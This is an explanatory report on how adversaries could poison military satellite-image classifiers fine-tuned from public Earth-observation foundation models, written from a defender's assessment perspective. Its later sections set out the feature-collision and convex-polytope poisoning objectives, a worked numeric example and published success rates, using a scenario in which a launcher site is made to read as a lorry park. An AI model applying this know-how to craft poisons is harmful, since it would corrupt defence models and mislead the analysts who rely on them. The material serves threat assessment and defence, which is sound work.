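# Poisoning risk when military image models are fine-tuned from public Earth-observation foundation models

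## Foundation models for satellite imagery and how their users can be poisoned

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that its developers train once on broad data and other people then adapt to their own tasks. An Earth-observation foundation model learns from satellite and aerial images of the Earth's surface. Several developers publish such models for anyone to download. A defence organisation can adapt one to pick out missile launchers or warships, and an adversary can download the same file. This shared access matters because of data poisoning, an attack in which someone puts misleading examples, called poisons, into a model's training data so that the finished model makes an error the attacker wants.

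### From unlabelled archives to a working classifier

Satellites supply images much faster than experts can label them with the answers a model should learn to give. *Scalable and Trustworthy Earth Observation Foundation Models* (Imtiaz, Nasr Azadani and Alamdari, 2026) contrasts the vast, global image archives with expert labels that are expensive, late and unevenly spread. The shortage is worst where annotators must mark every pixel of a large area, a case that *Foundation Models in Remote Sensing* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2026) singles out. Pre-training works around the shortage by giving the model a task whose answers come from the images themselves.

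In masked auto-encoding, one of the main pre-training methods, the training software hides random patches of an image and the model reconstructs them from the rest. Cazares (2026), in *The Emerging Paradigm of Geospatial Foundation Models*, describes the model at this stage as having two parts. A backbone turns the visible patches into a compact numerical description, and a temporary head uses that description to fill in the missing pixels. The software compares the result with the original image and adjusts both parts to reduce the difference. When pre-training ends, the developers discard the head and keep the backbone.

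Contrastive learning instead trains the backbone on pairs of images, teaching it to give similar descriptions to images that belong together and dissimilar ones to images that do not. For satellite data, Imtiaz and colleagues suggest pairs such as images of the same place in two seasons, or an optical and a radar image of one area. They also warn that a careless choice of pairs can teach the backbone to treat real changes on the ground as noise.

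The numbers that the backbone produces for an image are its features, and the backbone, seen as a function from images to features, is a feature extractor. To get a useful classifier out of it, the defender attaches a new head and trains that head on labelled images. The head can be very simple. If *f(x)* stands for the features of image *x*, a linear head computes one score for each class *c*,

*s_c(x) = w_c · f(x) + b_c*,

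and answers with the class that has the highest score. Training the head means finding weights *w_c* and offsets *b_c* that fit the labelled examples. The head receives only the features and never the image, so two images with identical features get the same answer, whatever they show to a human eye. Poisoning by feature collision exploits this property.

Fine-tuning adapts a backbone to a task using labelled images, and the resulting model is called a fine-tune. Cazares distinguishes head-only fine-tuning, which leaves the backbone frozen (its weights do not change), from full fine-tuning, which retrains the backbone along with the head. Adapters are a middle option in which the user trains a small set of added or selected weights while most of the backbone stays fixed. Full fine-tuning may give the highest accuracy, but Cazares cautions that the gain may not justify the computation required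 and advises users to measure both.

A pre-trained model can be adapted to a new task with few labelled images. Agrawal, Sathish and Nambiar (2026), in *Satellite Pretraining Is Not One Thing*, tested 14 frozen backbones on five collections of overhead images, using a tenth of each collection for training and the rest for testing. The smallest collection provided 210 training images across 21 classes, or about ten per class. With these, a linear head on SatDINO, a backbone pre-trained on satellite imagery, classified 93.5% of the test images correctly. Training a whole network from scratch takes far more labelled images. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, considered even 2,500 labelled photographs of everyday objects too few for such a network to generalise well. A military user with a few dozen confirmed images of a new type of launcher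 would therefore have little choice but to build on an existing model.

That model could be a generic one. Agrawal and colleagues also compared five satellite backbones with generic counterparts of similar design. On most datasets, satellite pre-training helped in three of the pairs and hurt in two, in one case by as much as 22.5 percentage points with a linear head. A defender who tests candidates properly may well choose a backbone pre-trained on web photographs. It would be about as exposed to poisoning, since the weights of the generic models in that comparison are public too.

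### Where an adversary can touch the chain

*Preventing Clean Label Poisoning using Gaussian Mixture Loss* (2020) describes the basic situation with three people. Charlie trains a huge network and puts the weights online. Bob wants to fine-tune it with downloaded data, and Alice slips poisoned examples into that data without Bob noticing. In a military setting, Bob is the defence organisation and Alice is a hostile state, but much of Bob's data would come from sensors rather than the web, which changes what Alice can do.

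The chain begins with the public weights. Some developers also publish their source code and training data, as Herzog, Bastani and colleagues (2025) did in *OlmoEarth*. An adversary can study such a backbone and run any image through it, but doing so does not alter the defender's copy.

The adversary has real influence over the images that the defender collects for fine-tuning, because a state that controls what stands on its own airfields also controls part of what foreign image archives contain. If the defender also uses open datasets, the adversary may be able to contribute edited files, which gives it much finer control than it has over a scene on the ground.

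The defender's analysts then label the images, and the adversary has no influence over this step. The adversary also cannot reach the trained head directly, and the head is probably secret. But the head is trained on the images and labels, so an adversary who influenced the images has indirectly influenced the head. The last link is the deployed model, to which the adversary can present objects by leaving them where a satellite will pass.

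Cazares counts this division of labour as a security advantage because the provider of the backbone never needs to know the user's labels or purpose. The claim deserves some scrutiny, since Cazares works at Google Public Sector, part of a company that provides such models. The arrangement does let users keep this information secret, but it doesn't make the training images trustworthy. Even if an organisation's labels never leak, its analysts could be attaching them to scenes that an adversary has arranged.

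### The threat model

In this threat model, the attacker influences what the sensors see, the defender labels every image honestly, and the backbone is uncompromised. The attack is therefore clean-label poisoning, in which every poisoned image has the label an honest annotator would give it. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) introduced this idea and the feature-collision method in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. Their attacker knows the model and its parameters but not the training data, and needs no inside access to the labelling process.

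Suppose that the target, the image the attacker wants the finished model to misclassify, shows a particular launcher site. The poison is an image that any analyst would label as a lorry park, but its features nearly match those of the launcher site. Training pushes the head to classify the poison as a lorry park. Because the two images have such similar features, the head is then likely to classify the launcher site as a lorry park too. Checking for labelling mistakes would not reveal the poison, since its label is correct.

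In the experiments behind this picture, Shafahi and colleagues edited the pixels of image files. An adversary who works through the defender's sensors can only place and arrange objects, and the resulting image also depends on the angle of view, the weather and the season. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing*, report that earlier work on physical attacks against trained remote-sensing models identified viewpoint and change over time as the two main difficulties. Both would presumably make staged poisoning harder too. Published success rates for edited files therefore come from attacks with more control over the image than a sensor-bound adversary is likely to have.

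Two other attacks look similar but call for different defences. In the first, the attacker tampers with the backbone. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, use the term "model poisoning" for attacks that control a model's parameters and distinguish it from data poisoning. In the second, the attacker corrupts the pre-training data. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, note that the damage can then persist even when the user fine-tunes on clean data. Verifying where a backbone came from helps against a doctored file but not against a poisoned training image, which can work even when the backbone is authentic.

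The other attack is evasion, which fools a finished model at the moment of use. The attacker changes the object or its image, for instance with a small perturbation that a person would overlook. In feature-collision poisoning, the target is unchanged, and the error is already in the head when the target appears. The method also differs from a backdoor, which trains the model to respond to a trigger pattern that the attacker must later add to the image. The absence of a trigger is convenient for a military adversary, because it doesn't have to attach anything to the launcher. However, the adversary must know in advance, and fairly precisely, what the target image will look like. When Schwarzschild and colleagues merely flipped the target image left to right, feature collision succeeded in only 7% of trials.

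Attacks also differ in how much damage they aim to do. A targeted attack seeks one or a few errors without changing the rest of the model's behaviour, while an indiscriminate attack seeks to lower accuracy overall. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) shows that the second kind can work against fine-tuned heads, reporting a fall in accuracy from 93% to about 60% in the harsher of two settings. A defender would notice a loss of that size in any acceptance test, and removing anomalous training points brought accuracy back to 86%. When Shafahi and colleagues ran targeted attacks on a frozen extractor, the model got the chosen target wrong, but overall accuracy dropped by only 0.2% on average from 99.5%. An organisation that checked only average accuracy would have accepted that model. Targeted errors are therefore the main concern for a military user,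 who may care far more about one site than about the average.

### What the attacker has to know

Knowledge of the feature extractor matters most in poisoning a fine-tune. Schwarzschild and colleagues, who test attacks on frozen extractors, call an attack white-box if the attacker has the victim's extractor, and black-box if the attacker must craft poisons on a surrogate, a different model that stands in for the victim's. Official guidance by Vassilev and colleagues defines the terms differently. Their white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data, and an attacker who has the model and its parameters but not the training data is "gray-box". An adversary who has downloaded the defender's public backbone but has never seen the defender's labelled images is therefore white-box by Schwarzschild and colleagues' definition and gray-box by Vassilev and colleagues'.

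This distinction explains much of the method's uneven record. In 2018, Shafahi and colleagues ran 1,099 independent trials against a frozen extractor that the attacker knew, using a single poison in each. The target received the attacker's label in every trial, an attack success rate of 100%. They warned that this would not hold in general. Their head had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit every example exactly, including the poison. Many users of foundation models may be in a similar position, because they turn to these models when they have few labels.

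Later tests were much less favourable to the attacker. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Schwarzschild and colleagues found that feature collision succeeded 22% of the time when the attacker had the frozen extractor and 7% when it did not. On a second set, TinyImageNet, the rates were 49% and 2%. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) explains that attackers do worse without the extractor because each extractor has its own feature space, and two images that are close together in one may not be close in another.

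Retraining the backbone also makes poisoning harder. When Shafahi and colleagues trained all layers of a network, the early layers adjusted so that the poisoned image's features moved back among those of its own class, and the boundary between the classes hardly shifted. The attack needed about fifty poisoned images per target to work, and even then its success rate reached 60% at best.

The attacker's lack of access to the extractor, or changes to the extractor during training, only partly explain why feature collision failed in the stricter tests. The steep drop from 49% to 2% fits this explanation well. But 22% is also far below 100%, and in those trials the attacker had the victim's exact extractor, which the victim kept frozen. The later tests used different images and models, limited how far a poison could depart from the original picture, and drew targets and classes at random. Changes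 like these must account for some of the decline, and a public backbone does not reverse them.

When a defender builds on a public backbone, an attacker who knows which one has the feature extractor, and an attacker who does not know may be able to guess. Goldblum and colleagues consider the threat realistic because most fine-tuning starts from standard public models. They point out that an attacker can collect many of these models and craft poisons that cause feature collisions in all of them. If the defender also freezes the backbone, as scarce labels and limited computing power encourage, fine-tuning does not change the features on which the poison depends.

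A defence organisation needs to know whether feature collision, with those obstacles removed, succeeds often enough on overhead imagery to matter when the attacker may have to introduce the poison through the sensor. It also needs to know how much protection a private backbone, whose weights outsiders cannot obtain, would restore, and whether a sovereign backbone, which a state or alliance trains or controls itself, would justify the expense.

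## Establish which backbone is in use and who else can obtain it

The poisoning risk depends heavily on whether the attacker has the defender's feature extractor, so an assessment should begin by recording which backbone model, version and weights file each fine-tune started from, and everyone who could have the same file.

### Identifying the exact weights

The record must state which set of weights the fine-tune uses, because a single model name can cover several sets, each a separate feature extractor. The model card (the descriptive page that accompanies the download) for IBM and NASA's *Prithvi-EO-2.0* lists six sets, ranging from 5 million to 600 million parameters. Four of the six can also take the place and date of an image into account.

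Version numbers matter for the same reason. OlmoEarth is an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). According to Jimmy Guerrero of the software company Voxel51, version 1.2 removed striped artefacts that version 1 had left in its features. An organisation that stayed on version 1 therefore has a different feature extractor from one that upgraded, although both would say they use OlmoEarth.

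The record should also include a cryptographic hash of the weights file, a short code computed from the file's contents. Matching hashes show that two files are identical, but the same model can be stored in files with different hashes. *Prithvi EO 2.0 transformers*, by BiliSakura, repackages the Prithvi weights with new names and its own loading code. If the conversion was faithful, this copy produces the same features as the original despite its different hash. The assessor can check this by running a few images through both copies and comparing the features.

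Sometimes an organisation starts from another person's fine-tune. For example, one user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face has published *prithvi-firescars*, a fine-tune of the 600-million-parameter Prithvi that marks burnt areas. An organisation that built on it would need to record both models, because the user may have changed Prithvi's weights during training. Anyone can download the fine-tune, although its page showed only six downloads in the previous month. The organisation should also record whether it froze the backbone during its own training.

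### What outsiders can compute

With open weights such as Prithvi's, an attacker can compute the features of any image, and how a small change to the image would affect them, as often as they like without being noticed. If the defender keeps the backbone frozen, the defender's model uses these same features, so this is the white-box case.

Nobody can list everyone who holds such a file. Clark University's *Sprinting to space* reports more than 710,000 downloads across all Prithvi versions, but the number of users may be lower or higher, since one user may download a file many times or pass a single copy to many others. The developers don't know who all the users are either. According to NASA's *Planet in a Program* (2026), NASA and IBM were unsure what anyone would do with the first version when they released it in 2023, and they learned from an unexpected email that one group was using it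 to predict locust breeding grounds.

Clay is another open model, with 201 million parameters in its first full version. Its makers trained it on 70 million image tiles from several sensors, including radar, and published the weights and some ready-made features. Clay Foundation's *Pretrained Model release v1.0* (2024) acknowledges that people can use Earth-observation data for harm and that the makers cannot control how anyone uses a fully open model.

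Google DeepMind was more restrictive with AlphaEarth Foundations. As Herzog and colleagues explain, Google released yearly features, also called embeddings, but not the model that computes them. An attacker can look up the features of a place in a past year and search for other places with similar ones, but it can't compute features for its own images. To see how rearranging a site would change the features, it would have to wait until Google published that year's features. The attacker could instead train a surrogate to imitate the model, using pairs of satellite images and published features, but it is unclear how well poisons made with the surrogate would work against the real features.

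The same restriction limits what a defender can do with AlphaEarth, because one description per place per year does little to help find a launcher that stays for a week.

Some owners keep their model's weights secret but let customers submit images and receive features. This may protect the model less than it seems. In *Pre-trained Encoder Inference*, Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who could only query general-purpose image models, and still produced images whose features were close to those of chosen photographs. Those images did not have to look like anything in particular, whereas a clean-label poison must look correctly labelled to an analyst, so the result doesn't show that an attacker could make such poisons through queries alone. It is still a good reason to ask the supplier of a closed model who else can submit images to it.

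Suppliers can also deliver closed weights into air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection. In February 2026 the satellite-imagery company Vantor, formerly Maxar Intelligence, announced an agreement to integrate Google's Earth AI imagery models into its Tensorglobe platform. Vantor (2026) says it can install the models in classified and air-gapped environments and retrain them there on a customer's data. An outsider with neither the weights nor query access cannot compute the model's features and must use a surrogate model.

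Even so, the customer is unlikely to be the only one with the weights. Google presumably keeps the originals, Vantor needs a copy to install, and other customers may have the same version. A customer that retrains the backbone on its own data ends up with weights that differ from everyone else's, but one that trains only a head shares its feature extractor with every other customer on that version.

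Fortune's *Inside the new open-source AI that helps anyone track a changing planet* (2025) described Google Earth AI as a closed system that requires access to cloud infrastructure. If cloud customers can query the version that Vantor installs, the air gap protects the defence user's data and head but not the feature extractor. A buyer should get a written answer on whether they can.

### What public documents show about defence use

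There is little public evidence that defence organisations fine-tune open Earth-observation models. The documented uses of Prithvi are civil. NASA describes versions fine-tuned in a collaboration with six American universities for floods, burn scars, fish ponds and forest biomass. Prithvi-EO-2.0 was trained on images at 30 metres per pixel, far too coarse to show a single launcher. This may limit its military appeal, though IBM and NASA report good benchmark results on much finer images.

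The case closest to the defence industry is a test in orbit. According to a NASA account in Coordinates' *GIS* (2026), researchers from Adelaide University, the European Space Agency (ESA), the satellite manufacturer Thales Alenia Space and an Australian research centre uploaded a compressed version of Prithvi to a South Australian government satellite and a Thales Alenia Space payload on the International Space Station. They tested flood and cloud detection, so this was not a military use.

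The engineering would suit a military satellite, however, because active satellites often can't receive large software updates. An operator would leave the backbone on board and upload only a small decoder, the equivalent of a head, for each new task, so the satellite might carry the same frozen, public backbone for its whole life.

The trade outlet ExecutiveBiz reports that Vantor uses AI to detect changes on the ground under a contract from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US military and intelligence services. The contract is part of a programme called Luno B. ExecutiveBiz does not identify the backbone or link the contract to the Google models.

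Vantor's February announcement does not name a defence customer for those models. In a later interview, Vantor's *The Future of Geospatial AI, Now* (2026), a company director says that customers have seen demonstrations, including one that monitored an international naval gathering. The article's example of operational use is a civil one, mapping tornado damage in Indiana. The arrangement is well documented as a product, but the evidence that armed forces use it comes from the vendor's general statements. It also involves closed models, so even confirmed military use would not be evidence about open ones.

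Coordinates also reports that the South Korean army is studying a platform that would apply AI to satellite and map data for tasks including target identification. The army plans to develop models that detect changes automatically, but the report doesn't mention a backbone.

China provides the clearest example of a military institution developing such models itself. *SARATR-X* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents a foundation model for recognising targets in synthetic-aperture radar (SAR) images, which a satellite can take at night and through cloud. Li and Yang work at the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese armed forces, and they list military reconnaissance as one use of this kind of recognition. The reference list of *XuanJian-DINOSAR* (2026), another radar model, includes a second version of SARATR-X from 2026. Researchers from the same university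 also contributed to *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for radar foundation models.

These papers document military research, but they don't show that an operational unit has fine-tuned the models. Publication also doesn't mean that outsiders can obtain the weights. Li and colleagues complain that the sensitivity of radar data has held back the sharing of code and data. Anyone assessing such a model has to check whether the weights can be downloaded and on what terms.

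Labelled images can spread as widely as model weights. *XuanJian-DINOSAR* also cites a target-recognition database from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. If a defender fine-tunes on a public dataset, an adversary may have some of the training data as well as the backbone, so the record should include open datasets too.

According to IBM Research's *Leading the way in open Earth observation AI*, IBM released the open model TerraMind in 2025 with ESA and a German supercomputing centre, and users download it more than 10,000 times a week. It is unclear whether any European armed force has fine-tuned it.

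None of these documents shows that a defence organisation has fine-tuned an open Earth-observation model for operational use. They don't rule it out either, since an organisation that had done so would have good reasons not to disclose it. Assessors inside a defence organisation are better placed to find out than outside observers, because they can ask the teams and contractors who trained its models.

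### What the licences do and don't prevent

Licences determine whether a law-abiding defence organisation may use a backbone. IBM and NASA publish Prithvi-EO-2.0 under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence with no clause against military use. Licence records can still be unclear, since the maker of *prithvi-firescars* lists the Prithvi base model's licence as MIT, which is also permissive, and advises users to check.

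Clay's licence terms are less clear. The project's 2024 release notes and a Clay Foundation model card place the weights under OpenRAIL-M, which prohibits certain uses. But Ecosyste.ms' *Clay Foundation Model*, a catalogue entry updated in November 2026, reproduces a project description that places both the code and the weights under the Apache licence. A Clay Foundation download page also carries an Apache label. Users should establish which terms apply to their version and keep a copy of them.

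Ai2 publishes OlmoEarth under its own licence and asks users to follow its guidelines on responsible use. In a software vendor's blog post, Guerrero says the licence bars military use and use by extractive industries. Because this is a secondhand account, a prospective military user should read the licence itself.

Meta's *DINOv3 License* (2025) covers an image backbone that a defender might consider instead of Prithvi or Clay. Users agree not to use the model for activities subject to ITAR, the US rules on trade in defence articles, or for "end uses prohibited by Trade Controls, including those related to military or warfare purposes". The quoted wording could exclude every military use or only those that trade law already prohibits, so a defence ministry would need legal advice before building on the model.

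An adversary can ignore these terms. If a user breaches the agreement, Meta may end it, and the user must then delete the model. But Meta would first have to discover the breach, and a state preparing poisons in secret has no need to publish results or sell a product that could reveal it. Such a state would also be unlikely to obey a Californian court's order to delete the file.

Restrictive licences may help an adversary slightly. If it expects the defence ministry to obey them, it can concentrate on permissively licensed models.

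### How an adversary can learn which backbone it is

People often disclose which backbone they use. The researchers who ran the orbital test identified their model as Prithvi and named both platforms that carried it. The maker of *prithvi-firescars* identified the exact parent model and published the full training configuration. In the Vantor interview, the company's director lists masked auto-encoders, OWL-ViT and SigLIP as models inside Sentry, its monitoring application. Google has published general-purpose models under the last two names, so a reader of that interview could at least choose a sensible surrogate.

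The DINOv3 licence requires anyone who supplies a third party with a model derived from DINOv3 to display "Built with DINOv3" prominently on a related website, interface or document. Tenders can also reveal the backbone if a buyer specifies one or asks bidders to describe theirs in a document that later becomes public. Defence organisations should therefore check what their contractors publish as well as their own papers and notices.

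Even if nobody discloses the backbone, an adversary may be able to infer it from the fine-tuned model's answers. *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (2021) considers an attacker who has a list of candidate backbones and sees only the model's top answer to each query. Fu and colleagues later tested a similar method on image classifiers they built from six public backbones and three standard datasets, and on a system that generates text about images. They identified the hidden backbone in most cases, at an estimated cost of no more than $100 per candidate.

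Fu and colleagues report no false positives, even when the true backbone was missing from the list of candidates. However, they calculate that their statistical threshold would allow a false-positive rate of about 4.5%.

These results depend on the test conditions. The attacker could submit any image to the finished model and query every candidate backbone, and the image classifiers all had frozen backbones. The tests used general-purpose backbones, so the success rate could be different for satellite models.

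An adversary could not query a classifier on a closed military network, but might be able to query a commercial product from the same contractor. If the contractor used one backbone for both, the product would reveal which backbone the military model was built on. Exporting the military system to a partner with weaker controls could also reveal it.

Research on language models suggests that the problem is not limited to image classifiers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that a fine-tuned model's answers often remain close to those of its parent, and that a tester can identify the parent fairly accurately from queries alone. This is only indirect evidence about satellite models, because a language model's answers contain much more information than a single class label.

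An adversary might get the fine-tune's weights by capturing a drone or stealing a file, and could then compare them with those of public models. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) tested such a comparison on groups of ten parent models with twelve fine-tunes each. In one experiment, the method reached an F1 score of 81.7%, a measure that both false links and missed links reduce.

Defenders can use the same kind of test to check a contractor's account of where a model came from. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) addresses false claims about a model's origin and reports reliable results for classifiers, image generators and language models. Relying on such a test alone would be unwise, given the errors in the other experiment. A simpler approach would be to require the supplier by contract to name the parent model and provide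 the hash of the original file, and to use the test to check that information.

Keeping the choice of a public backbone secret is useful but offers limited protection. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* notes that practitioners often draw on very few pre-trained models. An attacker who doesn't know which one the defender chose therefore has only a few candidates to cover. An assessor should assume that the adversary has the feature extractor unless the adversary can't obtain its weights.

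## How a poison is aimed at a known feature extractor

An attacker who has the defender's feature extractor can measure how closely the features of any two images match. In a feature collision attack, the attacker uses that measurement to search for an image that looks to a person like one class but has the features of another.

### The feature-collision objective

The search starts from two images, the target *x_t* and a base image *x_b*. The base image is an ordinary picture from the class that the attacker wants the model to assign to the target. If the target is a launcher site, the base image might be a genuine picture of a lorry park. Shafahi and colleagues define the poison as the image *x* that minimises

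*‖f(x) − f(x_t)‖² + β‖x − x_b‖²*.

The squared double bars denote the sum of the squared differences between two lists of numbers. The first term compares the features of the poison and the target, and is zero when they are identical. The second term compares the pixels of the poison and the base image, and is zero when the poison is an exact copy. The positive number *β* sets how much weight the pixel difference gets relative to the feature difference.

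The formula needs both terms. If *β* were zero, the solution would be the target image itself. An analyst would correctly label it as a launcher site, giving the defender a useful training example. With a very large *β*, the solution would be the untouched lorry park, which would not change how the model classifies the launcher site. A working poison lies between these extremes, with pixels close to those of *x_b* and features close to those of *x_t*.

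Such images can exist because the extractor reduces an image's pixel values to a much smaller set of numbers, so many different images have nearly the same features. Shafahi and colleagues also point to the complexity of deep networks, in which small, well-chosen changes to the pixels can change the features greatly.

An honest annotator sees only the pixels, which still show a lorry park, and labels the image as one. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 48 professional annotators looked for tampering in poisons from 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of those that altered features but left labels intact.

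However, the pixel term penalises changes to the base image without limiting them, so the search can still drift far from it. Schwarzschild and colleagues show a cat picture that became unrecognisable as a cat when it was turned into a poison, and an annotator would presumably query or discard it. Later work usually replaces the penalty with a cap on how much any pixel may change. Shafahi and colleagues also tried a cap, and their attack on a frozen extractor still succeeded every time when no pixel value could change by more than 1% of its full range.

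The formula contains neither the defender's head nor the defender's other training images. Goldblum and colleagues describe the attacker's full problem as a nested optimisation, in which the attacker chooses poisons so that a model the defender trains on them and the clean data gives the target the attacker's label. Solving that directly means simulating the defender's training, which takes a lot of compute. Feature collision skips the simulation and relies on the assumption that a head trained to label the poison correctly will give the target the same label. The attacker then needs only the target image, a base image and the extractor, which a public backbone supplies. However, the formula does not test whether the assumption holds.

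### A worked example with one feature

Suppose that a frozen extractor produces one number per image instead of hundreds or thousands. The training images of class A, lorry parks, have the values 0 and 1, and those of class B, launcher sites, have the values 4 and 5. The head is then a threshold, with A below it and B above it. Assume that training puts the threshold where it leaves the widest margin, halfway between the nearest images of the two classes, at (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5. The target, a launcher site that is not in the training data, has the value 3.6, so the head classifies it correctly as B.

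The attacker now adds a picture of a lorry park that also has the value 3.6, and the analyst labels it A. The highest class-A value is now 3.6, so the threshold moves to (3.6 + 4) / 2 = 3.8. The target falls below the threshold, so the head classifies it as A. The class-B training images at 4 and 5 are still above the threshold, so the head classifies every training image correctly and the defender sees nothing wrong.

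The match does not have to be exact. A poison at *p* puts the threshold at (*p* + 4) / 2, which exceeds 3.6 only if *p* is greater than 3.2. *p* must also be below 4, or no threshold could separate the two classes. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* gives the general condition that the target takes the poison's label if it is closer to the poison than the poison is to the boundary. A poison at 3.3 puts the threshold at 3.65. The poison is then 0.3 from the target and 0.35 from the threshold, so the attack works.

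The same poison can fail if its features change:

| Situation | Poison's value | Threshold | Answer for the target at 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | none | 2.5 | B, correct |
| The extractor the attacker used, frozen | 3.6 | 3.8 | A, wrong |
| A different extractor | 1.4 | 2.7 | B, correct |
| The attacker's extractor after retraining | 3.0 | 3.5 | B, correct |

In the third row, the defender uses an extractor that places the poison at 1.4, close to the other lorry parks, and the threshold hardly moves. In the last row, the attacker had the right extractor, but the defender retrained it, which moved the poison from 3.6 to 3.0. For simplicity, the example keeps the other images in place, although a new or retrained extractor would shift them too. The attacker therefore needs the right extractor, and retraining it can make the attack fail, but only if it moves the poison far enough.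 The last attack misses by only 0.1, and it would have worked if the poison had moved only to 3.3.

Where the poison has to land also depends on the defender's own images. If the nearest class-B image is at *b*, the poison has to land above 7.2 − *b*. Adding a launcher site at 3.7 raises that minimum from 3.2 to 3.5. With a launcher site at 3.5, no threshold can put the target in class A without also misclassifying that training image. In a real feature space the boundary can tilt as well as shift, so one extra image gives less protection than this, but images close to the target still seem to make the attack harder. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) reports that its attacks failed mainly when the training set contained images of the target's true class that were close to the target.

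A target that is already near the boundary is easier to flip. If the launcher site in the example had the value 3.0, any poison with a value between 2 and 4 would flip it. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern for another attack, gradient matching. The average success rate was about 94% against photographs that a clean model classified inconsistently during training. Against photographs that it classified consistently, the rate was as low as 47% for some of the attacker's chosen labels. Those networks were trained from scratch and the attacker knew their training data, so only the contrast between the two groups applies to fine-tuned models, not the exact rates. The contrast suggests that defenders should first check the sites that are hard for their clean model to classify.

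### The original experiments

Shafahi and colleagues tested feature collision in two experiments, one on a frozen extractor and one on a network they retrained in full. Both experiments are best read as the origin of the idea, because their conditions differ a good deal from those a military user would face.

Shafahi and colleagues used InceptionV3, a general-purpose image network, as the frozen extractor and trained a head to tell dogs from fish. The training set contained 900 photographs of each from ImageNet, a large public collection. The 1,099 targets were 698 photographs of dogs and 401 of fish. For each target, they made a poison from a photograph of the other animal, added it to the training set, and retrained the head from random starting weights.

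Every target received the wrong label, with a median confidence of 99.6%. An earlier method had reached 57% on the same task. Overall accuracy never fell by more than 0.4%.

Shafahi and colleagues also found that adding the poison rotated the boundary by 23 degrees on average. The boundary is a flat surface in a space of 2,048 dimensions, one for each feature InceptionV3 produces, and its rotation corresponds to the moving threshold in the worked example. Most of the rotation occurred during the first pass through the training data, which suggests that the attack does not depend on the defender choosing particular training settings.

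The perfect score is largely due to the head having more weights than there were training images. This was still true when Shafahi and colleagues added cats as a third class, which increased the training set to 2,700 photographs but gave the head three sets of 2,048 weights. All 100 attacks in that version also succeeded.

A defender can make the same comparison by multiplying the number of features by the number of classes, which gives the number of weights in the head, and checking whether the result exceeds the number of training images. If it does, the head can fit a poison, but the target image still may not be misclassified as the attacker intended. In the CIFAR-10 test where Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the attack succeeded only 22% of the time, the extractor was a ResNet-18, which has 512 features, and there were ten classes. The head therefore had 5,120 weights for 2,500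 training images, 25 of which were poisons.

For the second experiment, Shafahi and colleagues took a scaled-down AlexNet, an older network design, already trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They continued training all its layers with poisons in the data. They first tried a single poison, made from a picture of a frog and aimed at a picture of an aeroplane. It failed because retraining moved the poison's features back among those of the other frogs.

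The poison exploits a flaw in the early layers, which do not distinguish this particular frog image from an aeroplane. Because the image is labelled "frog", retraining those layers corrects the flaw. If the extractor is frozen, the flaw remains and training can adjust only the decision boundary.

To get round this, Shafahi and colleagues made about fifty poisons from different base images and blended a faint copy of the target into each. The overlay gave the poisons and the target shared features that retraining could not easily separate. The success rate rose with the number of poisons, reaching about 60% with fifty in trials that tried to get a bird classified as a dog. Retraining hardly moved the boundary, but it pulled the features of both the target and the poisons over to the other class.

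The attack failed without the overlay, without the collision step, or when all fifty poisons came from the same base image. In trials that tried to make the network classify aeroplanes as frogs, the success rate was 53% for randomly chosen aeroplanes and 70% for the fifty that the network recognised least confidently.

These requirements would be a serious obstacle for an adversary who can influence the training data only through the defender's sensors. Objects on the ground cannot reproduce a translucent copy of another site. Fifty poisons would also make up a large part of a training set of a few hundred images, whereas they are only 0.1% of CIFAR-10's 50,000. An adversary who contributes edited files to an open dataset could add the overlay but might still be caught. Shafahi and colleagues thought an auditor would be unlikely to notice the overlays, but only if the auditor did not know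 the target and did not see all the poisons side by side.

The retraining experiment also differs from ordinary fine-tuning. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that the same CIFAR-10 images were used for both pre-training and retraining, so the attacker was in effect altering the training data for the last few passes. When they used separate datasets for the two stages, feature collision did worse. The original experiment's network was also weak, with only 74.5% accuracy before any poisoning.

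### Surrounding the target with several poisons

An attacker who has to use a surrogate cannot check where a poison will be in the defender's feature space. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* identifies a second weakness of the original objective, which is that forcing hundreds or thousands of features to match at once often leaves visible traces of the target in the poison. In one example, a fish's tail appeared in a picture of a hook.

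The paper's alternative, the convex polytope attack, uses several poisons and requires only a weighted average of their features to match the target's. For *k* poisons *p_1* to *p_k* and a single extractor, the attacker minimises

*‖f(x_t) − Σ_j c_j f(p_j)‖²*, with every *c_j* ≥ 0 and *Σ_j c_j* = 1,

while keeping each poison within a pixel cap around its own base image. The search chooses both the poisons and their weights *c_j*. All the points that such averages can reach form a shape with the poisons at its corners. With two poisons it is a line segment, with three it is usually a triangle, and the general name is a convex polytope. The objective reaches zero once the target's features lie inside the shape or on its edge.

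At that point, a linear head that labels all the poisons A must label the target A too. With *s_A* and *s_B* as the head's scores for the two classes,

*s_A(x_t) − s_B(x_t) = Σ_j c_j [s_A(p_j) − s_B(p_j)]*.

If the head labels every poison A, each poison scores higher for A than for B. The target's score difference is a weighted average of the poisons' differences, with weights that are never negative and add up to one, so the target also scores higher for A than for B. The same argument works for any other class and every linear head, whatever else is in the training data. The paper also proves the converse, that if the target lies outside the shape spanned by the poisons' features, some linear head can label all the poisons A and the target something else.

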